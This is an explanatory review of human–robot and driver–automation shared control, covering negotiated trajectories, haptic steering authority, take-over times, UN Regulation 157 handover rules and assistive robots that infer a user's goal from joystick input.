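robot's cost = sum of 1000(p − r)² + 0.3Fᵣ² + 0.8Fₕ²

Here p is the object's position, h and r are the two destinations, and Fₕ and Fᵣ are the forces in newtons. The sums run over a number of future time steps. Being one metre off target adds 500 to the human's cost and 1,000 to the robot's. A push of 10 newtons adds 80 to both costs if it comes from the human, but only 30 if it comes from the robot. The researchers chose these weights so that the robot would do more of the work.

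Each partner's best push depends on what the other will do, so the simulation looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions from which neither partner gains by changing its own action alone. It calculates the human's best response to the robot's planned forces, then the robot's best response to the human's, and repeats until the forces settle. The partners carry out only the first step of the resulting plan before the calculation starts again.

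When both partners had the same destination, the object reached it and both forces fell to zero. When the destinations differed, the object stopped between them, closer to the robot's, and each partner kept pushing with about 10.7 newtons in the first direction and 4.3 in the second. In both directions, this is a little over 2 newtons per metre of disagreement, so the force grows with the disagreement as it does with springs.

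This control conflict lasts because neither partner gains by changing how hard it pushes while the other keeps pushing. If the human eases off, the object drifts toward the robot's destination, and that loss outweighs the effort saved. Pushing harder would move the object toward the human's destination, but not far enough to justify the extra effort. The same holds for the robot. Both would be better off if they stopped pushing at the same time, since the object would stay where it is and neither would spend any effort. But each could then gain by pushing again.

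*A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors* (Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet, 2012) proposed game theory as a general description of physical interaction. There is some evidence that people, too, get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both than cooperating. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks. Pairs of people mostly ended up at the Nash equilibrium, but when one person played both roles, with one hand for each, they found the cooperative solution. The difficulty therefore comes from having two separate decision makers, because a single person can relax both hands at once.

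People match the theory only approximately. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* reports experiments with a robot whose controller solves such a game. Predictions of people's torque were off by about 0.3 newton-metres on average, mostly because the model underestimated how much they would push. People did adapt skilfully to the robot's strategy, which the researchers regard as compelling evidence of game-like behaviour. It is weaker evidence that people settle on the particular forces the theory predicts.

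### Communication loops

When a human and a robot disagree about where to go, more skilful pushing can't end the conflict. Schneider and colleagues therefore place pushing in an action layer and the choice of path and end point in a trajectory layer above it. Two further layers handle splitting a job into subtasks and ordering them.

They draw the partnership as a graph. Each partner has one node in every layer, and the object and any communication device, such as a tablet, have their own nodes. Arrows show where energy or information flows. An arrow can't skip a layer, so a person's plan can reach the robot's plan only through a device that connects the two directly, or by passing down through the person's pushing, across the object, and up through the robot's sensing.

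A communication loop at a given layer is a closed path that starts at one partner's node, passes through the other partner's node in the same layer, and returns. In a loop at the trajectory layer, the human's and the robot's intended destinations affect each other. In a leader–follower arrangement, arrows leave the leader's node but none enter it. If the human leads, the robot learns and adopts the human's destination, while the robot's original destination has no effect on the human's. The two may still have a loop at the action layer, where each feels the other's force, as the person and the table robot did.

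Schneider and colleagues are interested in cooperation with equal authority, which they call "emancipated", following Simon Rothfuß's doctoral thesis *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (2022). In an experiment by Rothfuß and others, a person and an automated car used a tablet to agree on which way to turn at a junction, and the car then carried out the manoeuvre by itself. Reaching that agreement is a loop at the layer where partners decide what to do next. None of the six earlier systems that Schneider and colleagues redrew as graphs had a loop at the trajectory layer. *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023), a study of how pairs of people negotiate through the forces they exert, points out that researchers have often assumed the robot is subordinate.

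A loop is necessary for equal authority but does not guarantee it. The simulated tug-of-war had a loop at the action layer, yet the object stopped closer to the robot's destination. The graph also assumes that the human's destination is fixed, which is the only reason no arrow reaches the human's plan. In a leader–follower arrangement, the human still feels the robot resist and could change their mind about the destination.

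### Three ways to reach a compromise

To close the loop at the trajectory layer, Schneider and colleagues let both destinations move. They use a standard consensus rule from the theory of networked machines:

rate of change of h = −0.12(h − r′)

rate of change of r = −0.12(r − h′)

The symbol r′ is the robot's destination as the human understands it, and h′ is the human's destination as the robot understands it. Each partner shifts its own destination toward its estimate of the other's, by 12 per cent of the apparent gap per second. If both estimates are correct and the destinations start five metres apart, each initially shifts by 0.6 metres per second. After ten seconds, they are less than half a metre apart.

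The researchers compared three ways of supplying this information. In the first, both partners state their destinations exactly, for instance through a tablet or a second joystick. In the second, the human states a destination, but the robot's has to be inferred from its force. In the third, each infers the other's destination from force. The researchers also simulated a human leader whose destination stays fixed while the robot infers it and follows. Their results for the first direction, where the human began at 5 metres and the robot at 10, were:

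| Communication | Agreed position |
|---|---|
| Both destinations stated | 7.50 m |
| Human's stated, robot's inferred | 7.40 m |
| Both inferred | 7.32 m |
| Human leads, robot follows | 5 m |

In all three versions with a loop, the object reached the agreed position and the opposing forces died away. With a human leader, the robot's destination moved at a faster rate, 0.25 per second, and matched the human's after about 20 seconds. The object arrived about five seconds later.

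Stating destinations gives the exact midpoint, and Abbink and colleagues had recommended direct communication within a layer, but Schneider and colleagues see two drawbacks. Continually stating a path is extra work for someone who is already moving an object, and people often plan and move at the same time, so they may not be able to say what path they intend. The mixed version has a practical origin in *Negotiation-based cooperative planning of local trajectories* (2022), for which Schneider, Rothfuß and Hohmann built a robot that accompanies patients to examination rooms. For safety, the robot could not move its arm to signal to the patient, so it had to show its intention by how it travelled.

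To infer the other's destination, one partner starts with a guess and calculates the force the other would apply if the guess were right. It compares this with the force it feels and adjusts the guess in proportion to the error. In the second version, the estimate of the robot's destination became accurate after about ten seconds.

By the time the guesses become accurate, the partners have already made most of their concessions. The simulated human at first guessed, on balance, that the robot's destination was lower than it was. It therefore conceded too little, and the agreement ended up closer to the human's side. In the third version, the robot's guesses were also wrong at first. Better guesses later can't undo this, because the rule keeps no record of where either partner originally wanted to go, and neither has any reason to move once the two destinations coincide. The total shift was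 small, 18 centimetres in a five-metre dispute, but it came from errors in communication and not from either partner's preferences.

The midpoint itself depends on both partners conceding at the same rate. If the human's rate is a and the robot's is b, and both have accurate information, the rule leads to this position:

agreed position = (bh + ar)/(a + b)

Here h and r are the original destinations. If the human concedes at 0.04 per second and the robot at 0.12, they settle at 6.25 metres. If the human doesn't concede at all, they settle at 5 metres, which is the leader–follower result. In this model, the partners have equal authority when they concede at the same rate, and either can gain influence by conceding more slowly.

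### Would people concede like this?

No people took part in the simulation, and the simulated human followed the same rule as the robot. Agreement is almost inevitable when two destinations keep moving toward each other, but the simulation shows that the partners still agree when they have to guess each other's destinations from force.

Even that result depends on both partners knowing each other's cost weights. In the spring example, a robot that measures a pull of 30 newtons at 0.3 metres can't tell whether the person is pulling toward 0 metres with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre or toward 0.2 metres with a stiffness of 300. Both produce the same force until the crate moves. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that designers would first have to identify the weights, and that real people may not follow the consensus rule. They expect a person who is unhappy with the compromise to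 keep pushing.

The best evidence on how people concede comes from pairs of humans. In *Haptic Coupling to Negotiate Motion Plans*, De Vicariis, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) asked 30 pairs to move cursors clockwise through a set of points and back to the start. Each person first saw a suggested path, different from their partner's, and practised alone. The partners then made 120 movements joined by a virtual elastic band, with occasional trials without it. They could not see or hear each other.

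In one group, the two suggested paths took about the same effort, and the partners shifted slightly toward each other. In the other group, one partner had seen a smooth circle and the other a diamond that required a change of direction at every corner. The partner with the circle hardly changed and came to lead, while the partner with the diamond adapted. Some of the coordination lasted after the researchers removed the connection.

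Partners in the first group thus made roughly equal concessions, but in the second group the easier plan prevailed. A robot that expects equal concessions from every partner would misjudge someone whose plan is much easier or harder than its own. The experiment also provides only limited evidence about disagreements over destinations, because both partners had to pass through the same points and disagreed only about the path between them.

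A compromise can also be worse than either plan. If the person wants to pass a pillar on the left and the robot plans to pass it on the right, a route halfway between would hit the pillar. The simulated floor had no obstacles, so every point between the two destinations was acceptable. Where the options are separate, as at the road junction, the partners need to choose one. The rule also ignores the partners' reasons. A robot that has detected a hazard at the human's destination would still concede at the usual 12 per cent per second, even though one argument for equal authority is that human and robot perceive different things and can combine what they know.

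### Changing the robot's path with a push

Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, took a more direct approach and tested it with people. Under the usual method, called impedance control, a robot behaves like a spring centred on its planned path. A person can push it aside, but the plan stays the same, so they have to keep pushing. Losey and O'Malley let the push change the next stretch of the plan as well:

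new path = old path + μδHF

F is the person's force, δ is the time between updates, and H is a fixed, smooth bump that falls to zero at both ends. The researchers derived its shape by balancing movement in the direction of the push against the need to avoid jerky motion. The number μ sets the arbitration, or how far a given push bends the path. When μ is large, even a light push bends the path a long way, while a value near zero makes the path almost impossible to change. The bumps add up as the person keeps pushing, and once the person stops, the robot smoothly rejoins its original path.

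Ten people tried this with a robot that guided their wrists as they moved a cursor around a circle. The planned path ran through two obstacles, which they had to steer around. The new method cut their average torque from 4.64 to 2.25 newton-metres and the share of time they spent pushing from 58 to 21 per cent. It also made the movement smoother. Collisions and tracking errors rose somewhat, but neither increase was statistically significant in this small group.

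This suits someone who sees an obstacle the robot has missed, but not someone who wants to go somewhere else, because the robot always returns to its own path. Losey and O'Malley acknowledge that the person can't change the overall timing either. In the Karlsruhe graph, the human leads while pushing and the robot leads the rest of the time, so the two never negotiate.

Schneider, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning through Negotiation for a Stand-Up Aid*, compared this method with negotiation. They simulated a robot arm that helps someone out of bed. The person's preferred path gradually moved 13 centimetres away from the robot's. For 40 seconds the simulated person insisted on it, then stopped pushing. The researchers measured effort as force added up over time:

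| Method | Effort | Result while the person insisted |
|---|---|---|
| Bending the path, μ = 0.05 | 28.85 N·s | Swung back and forth, about halfway on average |
| Bending the path, μ = 0.06 | 27.18 N·s | Growing swings, about halfway on average |
| Negotiation | 15.58 N·s | Almost reached the person's path |

The comparison covers only two settings of μ and one assumed pattern of human pushing. The researchers attribute the swings to that assumed pattern, so real people might not produce them. The negotiated path also returned to the robot's own path once the person let go. The robot had given way without changing its destination, so this was a weaker agreement than the consensus over the heavy object.

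The negotiating robot estimates the person's stubbornness to decide how far to yield. The method comes from *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (Schneider, Straky and colleagues, 2024). That paper simulates a person and a robot in a corridor, where the person pushes to get around a puddle. The robot gives way when the person insists and takes the lead when they relax. The paper assumes that people are more stubborn when the robot departs further from what they asked for, but its formula multiplies the person's force by a factor that shrinks as this departure grows. A robot that ignores a request would therefore score the person as less stubborn and yield less. The version for the stand-up aid adds a term that grows as long as the person keeps pushing, which should partly offset this.

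Force is also an awkward measure of conviction when the user is ill or frail. Both versions divide the person's force by a maximum that the designer sets. If that maximum suits a healthy adult, a weak patient who pushes as hard as they can will seem easy to persuade.

### Evidence from people, and the final say

Experiments with people have so far tested parts of this process. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) describes a study of a robot that conveys its own intention to the user, a direction of communication that is often missing. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and the other two split between the two alternatives. Seven liked feeling the guidance through a haptic controller, and five preferred a joystick.

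*Promoting mutual adaptation in haptic negotiation using adaptive virtual fixture* comes closer to a full negotiation. The robot conveys information about its task and offers people several plans. People adapted to the robot easily and showed lower cognitive load than with traditional negotiation strategies. However, the robot selects the plans that best serve its own objective, so the person chooses from a list that already favours the robot. Johnson and colleagues made a similar objection to the old ten-level scale.

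By late 2025, the Karlsruhe researchers had not run human tests of their negotiation method for the stand-up aid, and Schneider and colleagues call for laboratory experiments. They consider equal authority well suited to agreeing on a path when there is time to do so, but think that one partner will probably need the final say when safety or time is critical. They do not say which partner should have it.

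## Sharing a steering wheel and handing it back

A car at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second, which leaves little time to resolve a conflict between the driver's steering and an automated system's. Engineers divide the driving between the two in two main ways. In haptic shared control, the driver and a motor both turn the steering wheel, and the driver can feel through the wheel how the automation is steering. In conditional automation, the car drives itself while the driver does something else, and it alerts the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Drivers who share the wheel keep most of their control but gain no free time, because they never stop driving. Conditional automation gives them free time, but they must then resume a task they have stopped following.

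### The torque on the wheel

Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, describe a steering wheel with three torques, or turning forces, acting on it. They come from the driver's hands, from a motor, and from the road through the steering linkage. The automation behaves like a damped spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle it has calculated. Leaving out the gearing between motor and wheel, its torque is:

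automation's torque = K(a − θ) + B(a′ − θ′)

θ is the wheel's angle, a is the angle the automation is aiming for, and θ′ and a′ are their rates of change. K is the stiffness of the guidance, and B is the damping, which resists sudden departures from the plan. Izadi and Ghasemi model the driver's arms in the same way, with an extra term for the arms' inertia. Drivers can change their arms' stiffness by gripping harder, using one hand instead of two, or tensing opposing muscles.

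When the wheel is still, the damping term disappears and only K(a − θ) remains. Abbink and colleagues call K, the stiffness around the automation's preferred angle a, its level of haptic authority. If the preferred angle is 0 degrees, straight ahead, and the stiffness is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, a driver who wants to hold the wheel at 20 degrees must supply 0.2 × 20 = 4 newton-metres, ignoring the road's torque. With less torque, the wheel stops between 0 and 20 degrees. If the driver's arms are as stiff as the guidance, it rests at 10 degrees, with the driver and the automation each applying 2 newton-metres.

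Designers can also cap the torque. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) describes a simulator experiment with 15 drivers in which the guidance could never exceed 5 newton-metres. With that cap, the driver in the example would need the following torque to hold the wheel at 20 degrees:

| Stiffness of the guidance | Torque without a cap | Torque with a 5 N·m cap |
|---|---|---|
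| 0.05 N·m per degree | 1 N·m | 1 N·m |
| 0.2 N·m per degree | 4 N·m | 4 N·m |
| 0.4 N·m per degree | 8 N·m | 5 N·m |

On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 5 newton-metres produces a force of about 26 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of 2.7 kilograms. Most adults could overcome that with one hand. The stiffness sets how firmly the guidance resists a small departure, and the cap lets a driver who really wants to turn do so.

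Some cars could instead combine the two partners' steering electronically, without connecting them through the wheel. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

car's steering input = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × automation's input

If λ is 0.5 and the driver inputs 20 degrees while the automation inputs 0, the car receives 10. The driver feels no resistance and may not know why the car turned so little. Turning the wheel to 40 degrees should raise the result to 20, but the automation can bring it back to 10 by inputting 20 degrees the other way. Abbink and colleagues call this method input mixing and conclude that it inherently gives the automation the final authority. That conclusion is too strong when λ is close to 1, but their other objection applies at any mixture. Unless the designers add feedback, the driver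 can't feel what the automation is doing, and if the mixture keeps changing, the driver has to keep relearning how far to turn the wheel.

### Tight and loose reins

The engineer Frank Flemisch and others proposed the horse as a model for this kind of car and called it the "H-metaphor". A rider on tight reins directs the horse closely and feels its every response. On loose reins, the horse chooses its own footing and follows the path, but the rider keeps hold of the reins, can feel where the horse is going and can tighten them again. In a car, tight reins correspond to soft guidance, with the driver doing most of the steering, and loose reins correspond to firmer guidance, where the driver keeps their hands resting on the wheel and corrects the steering occasionally.

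Abbink and colleagues recommend such metaphors for guiding design and explaining a system to its users. The horse metaphor could also mislead users, because a horse avoids trees for its own sake and sees most of them, while a car avoids only what its sensors detect and its designers planned for.

Some controllers automatically adjust how strongly they guide the steering wheel. In Izadi and Ghasemi's simulations, a driver and the automation have both detected an obstacle and negotiate through the wheel how to avoid it. The controller predicts a short time ahead and adjusts its stiffness and damping to keep a weighted sum of three quantities small: the gap between the wheel's angle and the driver's intended angle, the gap between the wheel's angle and the automation's intended angle, and the torque between the two. In what the paper calls autopilot mode, the automation hands authority to the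 driver by softening its guidance, which reduces the disagreement. In active safety mode, it stiffens its guidance when the driver's steering is not enough to avoid the obstacle.

In the earlier example, yielding might mean lowering the stiffness from 0.2 to 0.05, so that the driver needs 1 newton-metre instead of 4. Insisting might mean raising it to 0.4. As with the robot and the pillar, one partner needs to prevail if the two choose opposite sides of the obstacle. But insisting is safe only if the automation has assessed the danger correctly. A driver who steers less than the automation calculates is necessary may be half asleep, or may have seen a cyclist beside the car that the sensors missed. The simulations involved no real drivers, so they can't show how people would respond if the wheel stiffened.

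The automation also has to detect whether the driver disagrees. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, describes a method that multiplies each partner's torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short time. Suppose the car is moving left at 0.5 metres per second while the driver applies 3 newton-metres to the left and the automation applies 2 to the right. The driver scores 1.5 and the automation scores −1, so the driver is leading and the automation is resisting. The method works less well when the automation leads, which is when an insistent safety system would most need to detect disagreement. Wada acknowledges that it is difficult in that case to tell whether the driver is cooperating or fighting the wheel.

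Muscle activity is another ambiguous clue. A tight grip might mean that the driver wants control or is struggling and needs help. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a test of both possibilities with 10 drivers. One version of the guidance weakened as their grip tightened, and another strengthened.

### How drivers respond to guidance

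In *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021), Wang, Suga and colleagues asked 18 people to make double lane changes in a realistic driving simulator, both while attentive and while distracted. Each person drove without steering guidance, with guidance of fixed authority, and with guidance whose authority varied with their forearm muscle activity. Both attentive and distracted drivers had a lower workload and less risk of leaving the lane with the adaptive guidance than with fixed guidance or none.

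With the fixed guidance, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel, and they completed the manoeuvre faster. This helps when the guidance is correct, but when it is wrong, a loose grip offers little resistance and the car follows the automation's mistake. Overruling the guidance takes the same torque for everyone, but a distracted driver is less likely to apply it.

Abbink and colleagues describe a study on busy expressways around Minneapolis–Saint Paul that compared adaptive cruise control, which automatically follows the car in front, with an accelerator pedal that pushed back against the driver's foot as the gap closed. Drivers preferred the pedal to both cruise control and unassisted driving. Their main annoyance was having to switch cruise control off and on whenever traffic slowed. This is one of the few direct comparisons of shared with traded control, but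 it measured preference in stop-and-go traffic, which suits cruise control least.

A driver who gets used to support may also drive worse when it stops. Wada warns that sophisticated assistance can keep drivers from developing or maintaining their skills, which they need as long as they sometimes have to intervene. He proposes helping only as much as the person needs, so that the task stays demanding enough to learn from. He cites haptic guidance for reversing into a parking space, which improved people's performance while it was on and left them more skilful once it was off. Rehabilitation robots sometimes push patients away from the correct movement, because larger errors are easier to learn from. Wada rules this out for cars because drivers practise on real roads.

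### When the car asks for help

Carmakers describe automation using levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to intervene at once. At Level 3, called conditional automation, the driver no longer has to watch the road but must remain available to take over on request.

A Level 2 driver is meant to watch all along, but Wang and colleagues point out in their review that people who only supervise get bored and distracted, and come to trust the automation too much. A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so the car must be able to cope until the driver takes over again.

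The return of control begins with a take-over request, usually a light combined with a sound or a vibration. The driver has to notice it, look up, work out what is happening and choose a response. They also have to put their hands back on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, and then steer or brake. Researchers often record when the driver's eyes and hands return, but their most common measure is take-over time. This runs from the request, or from the event that requires action, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button.

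Taking hold of the wheel is much the same movement every time, but the information a driver needs to understand the situation changes from one take-over request to the next, and some of it is out of sight. A driver who looks up and sees cones closing the lane ahead can steer left within two seconds without knowing that a motorcycle is coming up on that side. A study of take-over times would count this as a quick response, even though someone who had been driving all along might have seen the motorcycle in the mirror earlier.

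### How long people take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Most of the studies appeared between 2015 and 2018, and only five took place in real cars. The average take-over time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

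Studies that compared two conditions directly found these average differences:

| Condition | Change in mean take-over time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Request that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |
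| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

People took over faster when they had less time, averaging 2.25 seconds in the most urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent. A slow take-over may therefore mean that the driver saw no reason to hurry, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. People were also one second faster on their second attempt, which suggests that experiments with several requests underestimate how long an unpractised driver would need.

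Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, a lecture on the results, Martens and Zhang (2020) stress that some individuals may have taken much longer than the averages and that collisions are outliers. In the original analysis, conditions with longer average times also had a much wider spread between drivers. Martens and Zhang add that they studied how quickly people took over, not how well.

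Liang (2025), at Delft University of Technology, cites the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that drivers with more time take over more slowly but perform better. The meta-analysis did find that they were slower, but the finding of better performance comes from Radlmayr and Bengler's earlier review of 11 studies, which Zhang and colleagues summarise. Radlmayr and Bengler also judged less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and others, in another review, considered ten seconds adequate.

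*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) examines what drivers do after they have taken the wheel. In its experiment, 41 people resumed manual control in a real car's cockpit surrounded by simulated traffic, while sensors recorded their steering, accelerating and braking 60 times a second. Unlike a single take-over time, these recordings can distinguish a smooth correction from a panicked swerve. The researchers used the first few seconds, when the driver's state of mind changes fastest and the risk is high, to build a computer model of how people regain control. The participants were 23 years old on average and came from one university, so the model may not fit older drivers.

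### The rules for handing over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h and lets some systems change lanes. A request to take over must follow this timetable:

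| Time since the request | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspend films and other entertainment on its screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthen the warning and, unless stationary, include a haptic signal |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which brings the car to a stop if the driver still has not responded |

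After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping immediately. Otherwise, it waits ten seconds, which is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, so most drivers should have their hands on the wheel well before then.

When a problem is known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue its request early enough to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. The request must therefore come more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down first.

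The car has much less time if something unexpected is blocking the lane. The regulation requires its sensors to detect at least 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h, a distance the car covers in just over four seconds. A distracted driver can't be relied on to look up, understand the situation and steer safely in that time. The regulation therefore requires the car to deal with emergencies itself, by braking hard if necessary. The ten-second handover suits limits that the car can detect in advance, or problems that leave it able to keep driving for a while.

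The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt, the car must ask them to take over. It also monitors signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls. The driver counts as available only if at least two of these signs have indicated this within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask the driver to take over.

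Once the car has requested a takeover, drivers can take control by holding the wheel, but only if the car also confirms that they are attentive. It may check that they are looking mainly at the road, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. This is a better test than grip alone because it includes where drivers are looking. It still can't establish what they have understood, and one glance in the right direction may be enough to pass.

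According to the regulation's introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules limit this. Steering overrides the automation only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration, which prevents accidental overrides. The car may also weaken or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision, and during an emergency manoeuvre the system may delay switching off until the danger has passed. The driver therefore has final control in ordinary driving, but the car can take it in the seconds before a crash. Izadi and Ghasemi's active safety mode works the same way, and it also depends on the car being right. The regulation does at least require the car to record every time it reduces or suppresses the driver's input.

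### What is on the road in late 2026

Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency describes automated lane keeping as one of the first commercially available technologies that let a driver safely hand over control, in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. In Germany, Mercedes-Benz has sold a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot and BMW has sold one called Personal Pilot, but it is unclear whether either was still on sale at the end of 2026.

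Other large manufacturers were still testing Level 3 cars. Volkswagen began tests on public roads in the Chinese city of Hefei in October and aims to have the technology ready by 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Volkswagen begins Level 3 autonomous driving road tests in east China* (2026). In December, TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported that the Chinese carmaker BYD had begun road tests of several vehicles. By then, China had published its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

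Mercedes's newest system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, keeps the driver in charge. *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* (DeMattia) explains that the system can drive through a city from start to destination, but as a Level 2 system it requires the driver to pay attention, hold the wheel and take over when needed. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reports that drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations that would confuse other systems. This is more like a rider's touch on the reins than a formal request and response.

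Regulators are also preparing for cars that never need to hand back control. A United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

### Handing over gradually

A car can hand back control through a short phase of shared steering. In the earlier example, the guidance might soften evenly from 0.2 newton-metres per degree to zero over five seconds. A driver holding the wheel 20 degrees from the automation's angle would need 4 newton-metres at first, 2.4 after two seconds and none at the end. If the guidance instead stopped suddenly while the driver was pushing against it with 4 newton-metres, the wheel could jerk and the car swerve.

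UN Regulation 157 permits a gradual handover but does not require one. When the lane keeping system switches off, the car may keep making steering corrections that fade while the driver gets used to steering again, but it must not automatically switch to another system that steers continuously.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested a shared phase with 32 drivers in a simulator. It improved safety on average, especially when the reason for the handover was unrelated to the driving. When another vehicle braked suddenly, the shared phase increased the differences between drivers, which the researchers attribute mainly to drivers who reported a higher mental workload with the shared strategy. Those drivers had to deal with both the vehicle in front and a steering wheel still partly under automatic control.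 The researchers suggest training people to avoid the overload.

The review by Wang and colleagues also cites an experiment in which continuous haptic feedback outperformed switching directly between supervising and steering. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) compared a two-phase haptic method with steadily fading out the automation's torque. In the experiment, 26 people took over an automated vehicle while keeping to their lane and while changing lanes. Because both methods were gradual, the results can't establish that either is better than a sudden switch.

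The evidence moderately favours a gradual handover when there is time for one. A period of shared steering steadies the car while the driver's hands adjust, and it may give the driver a few more seconds to look around. But the driver can follow the wheel's guidance smoothly without learning why the handover was needed. When the car in front brakes suddenly, there is no time for a gradual handover, and it is usually safer for the automation to brake first and hand over afterwards.

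## Assistive robots that guess the user's goal

Lane-keeping software can assume that the driver wants to stay on the road, because nearly everyone does. But when a robot arm helps a disabled person at a table and two cups are within reach, only the person knows which one they want. They could say so, but Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* that some goals are hard to specify precisely, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut. They and many other researchers therefore have the robot infer the goal from how the person moves a joystick.

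A typical joystick constrains the user because it controls only two of a robot hand's six degrees of freedom at a time. The user presses a button to switch between three modes, and reaching for one cup can take many switches. A robot that guesses the goal can move the hand along several degrees of freedom at once, so the user switches modes less often but has to accept some movements they didn't command.

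### Updating a belief about two cups

Suppose one cup is to the left of the robot's hand and the other to the right. The robot starts with a belief of 50 per cent in each. It assumes that people push the joystick toward the cup they want three times out of four, and the other way once in four, because they slip or overshoot. When the user pushes left, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in the left cup:

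P(left cup | push left) = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

Each further push to the left triples the odds:

| Pushes to the left | Odds on the left cup | Belief in the left cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96% |

A push straight ahead is equally likely for either cup, so it leaves the belief unchanged.

Real systems calculate these probabilities from costs. Javdani and colleagues assume that people are roughly efficient, so an input becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. If one push's cost is 1.1 units higher than another's, it is about a third as likely, because e^−1.1 is about 1/3. The calculation uses only the user's inputs, not the arm's own movements. If the arm's drift toward the left cup counted as evidence, the robot's help would raise the probability it assigns to its own guess.

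Javdani and colleagues also assume that the user never changes their mind. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out what happens when the user does. Evidence for the first goal accumulates, so a user who has pushed left 20 times and then decides on the right-hand cup needs 20 pushes to the right to bring the belief back to 50 per cent. Aronson and Short propose discounting old evidence by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a number slightly below 1 before each update. With 0.8, the odds in the example could never exceed 243 to 1, and four pushes to the right would make the right-hand cup the more likely goal. They derived this remedy from control theory and left testing it to future user studies.

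### Blending two commands

Once the robot has a guess, it has to combine its own plan with the user's. The usual method is the same weighted mixture as in cars that combine two steering inputs electronically. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, write it with α as the robot's share:

command = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

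Suppose the robot has wrongly guessed that the user wants the right-hand cup and plans to move right at 10 centimetres per second. The user holds the joystick fully to the left, which commands 10 centimetres per second to the left.

| α | User's part | Robot's part | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cm/s left | none | 10 cm/s left |
| 0.25 | 7.5 cm/s left | 2.5 cm/s right | 5 cm/s left |
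| 0.5 | 5 cm/s left | 5 cm/s right | none |
| 0.75 | 2.5 cm/s left | 7.5 cm/s right | 5 cm/s right |
| 1 | none | 10 cm/s right | 10 cm/s right |

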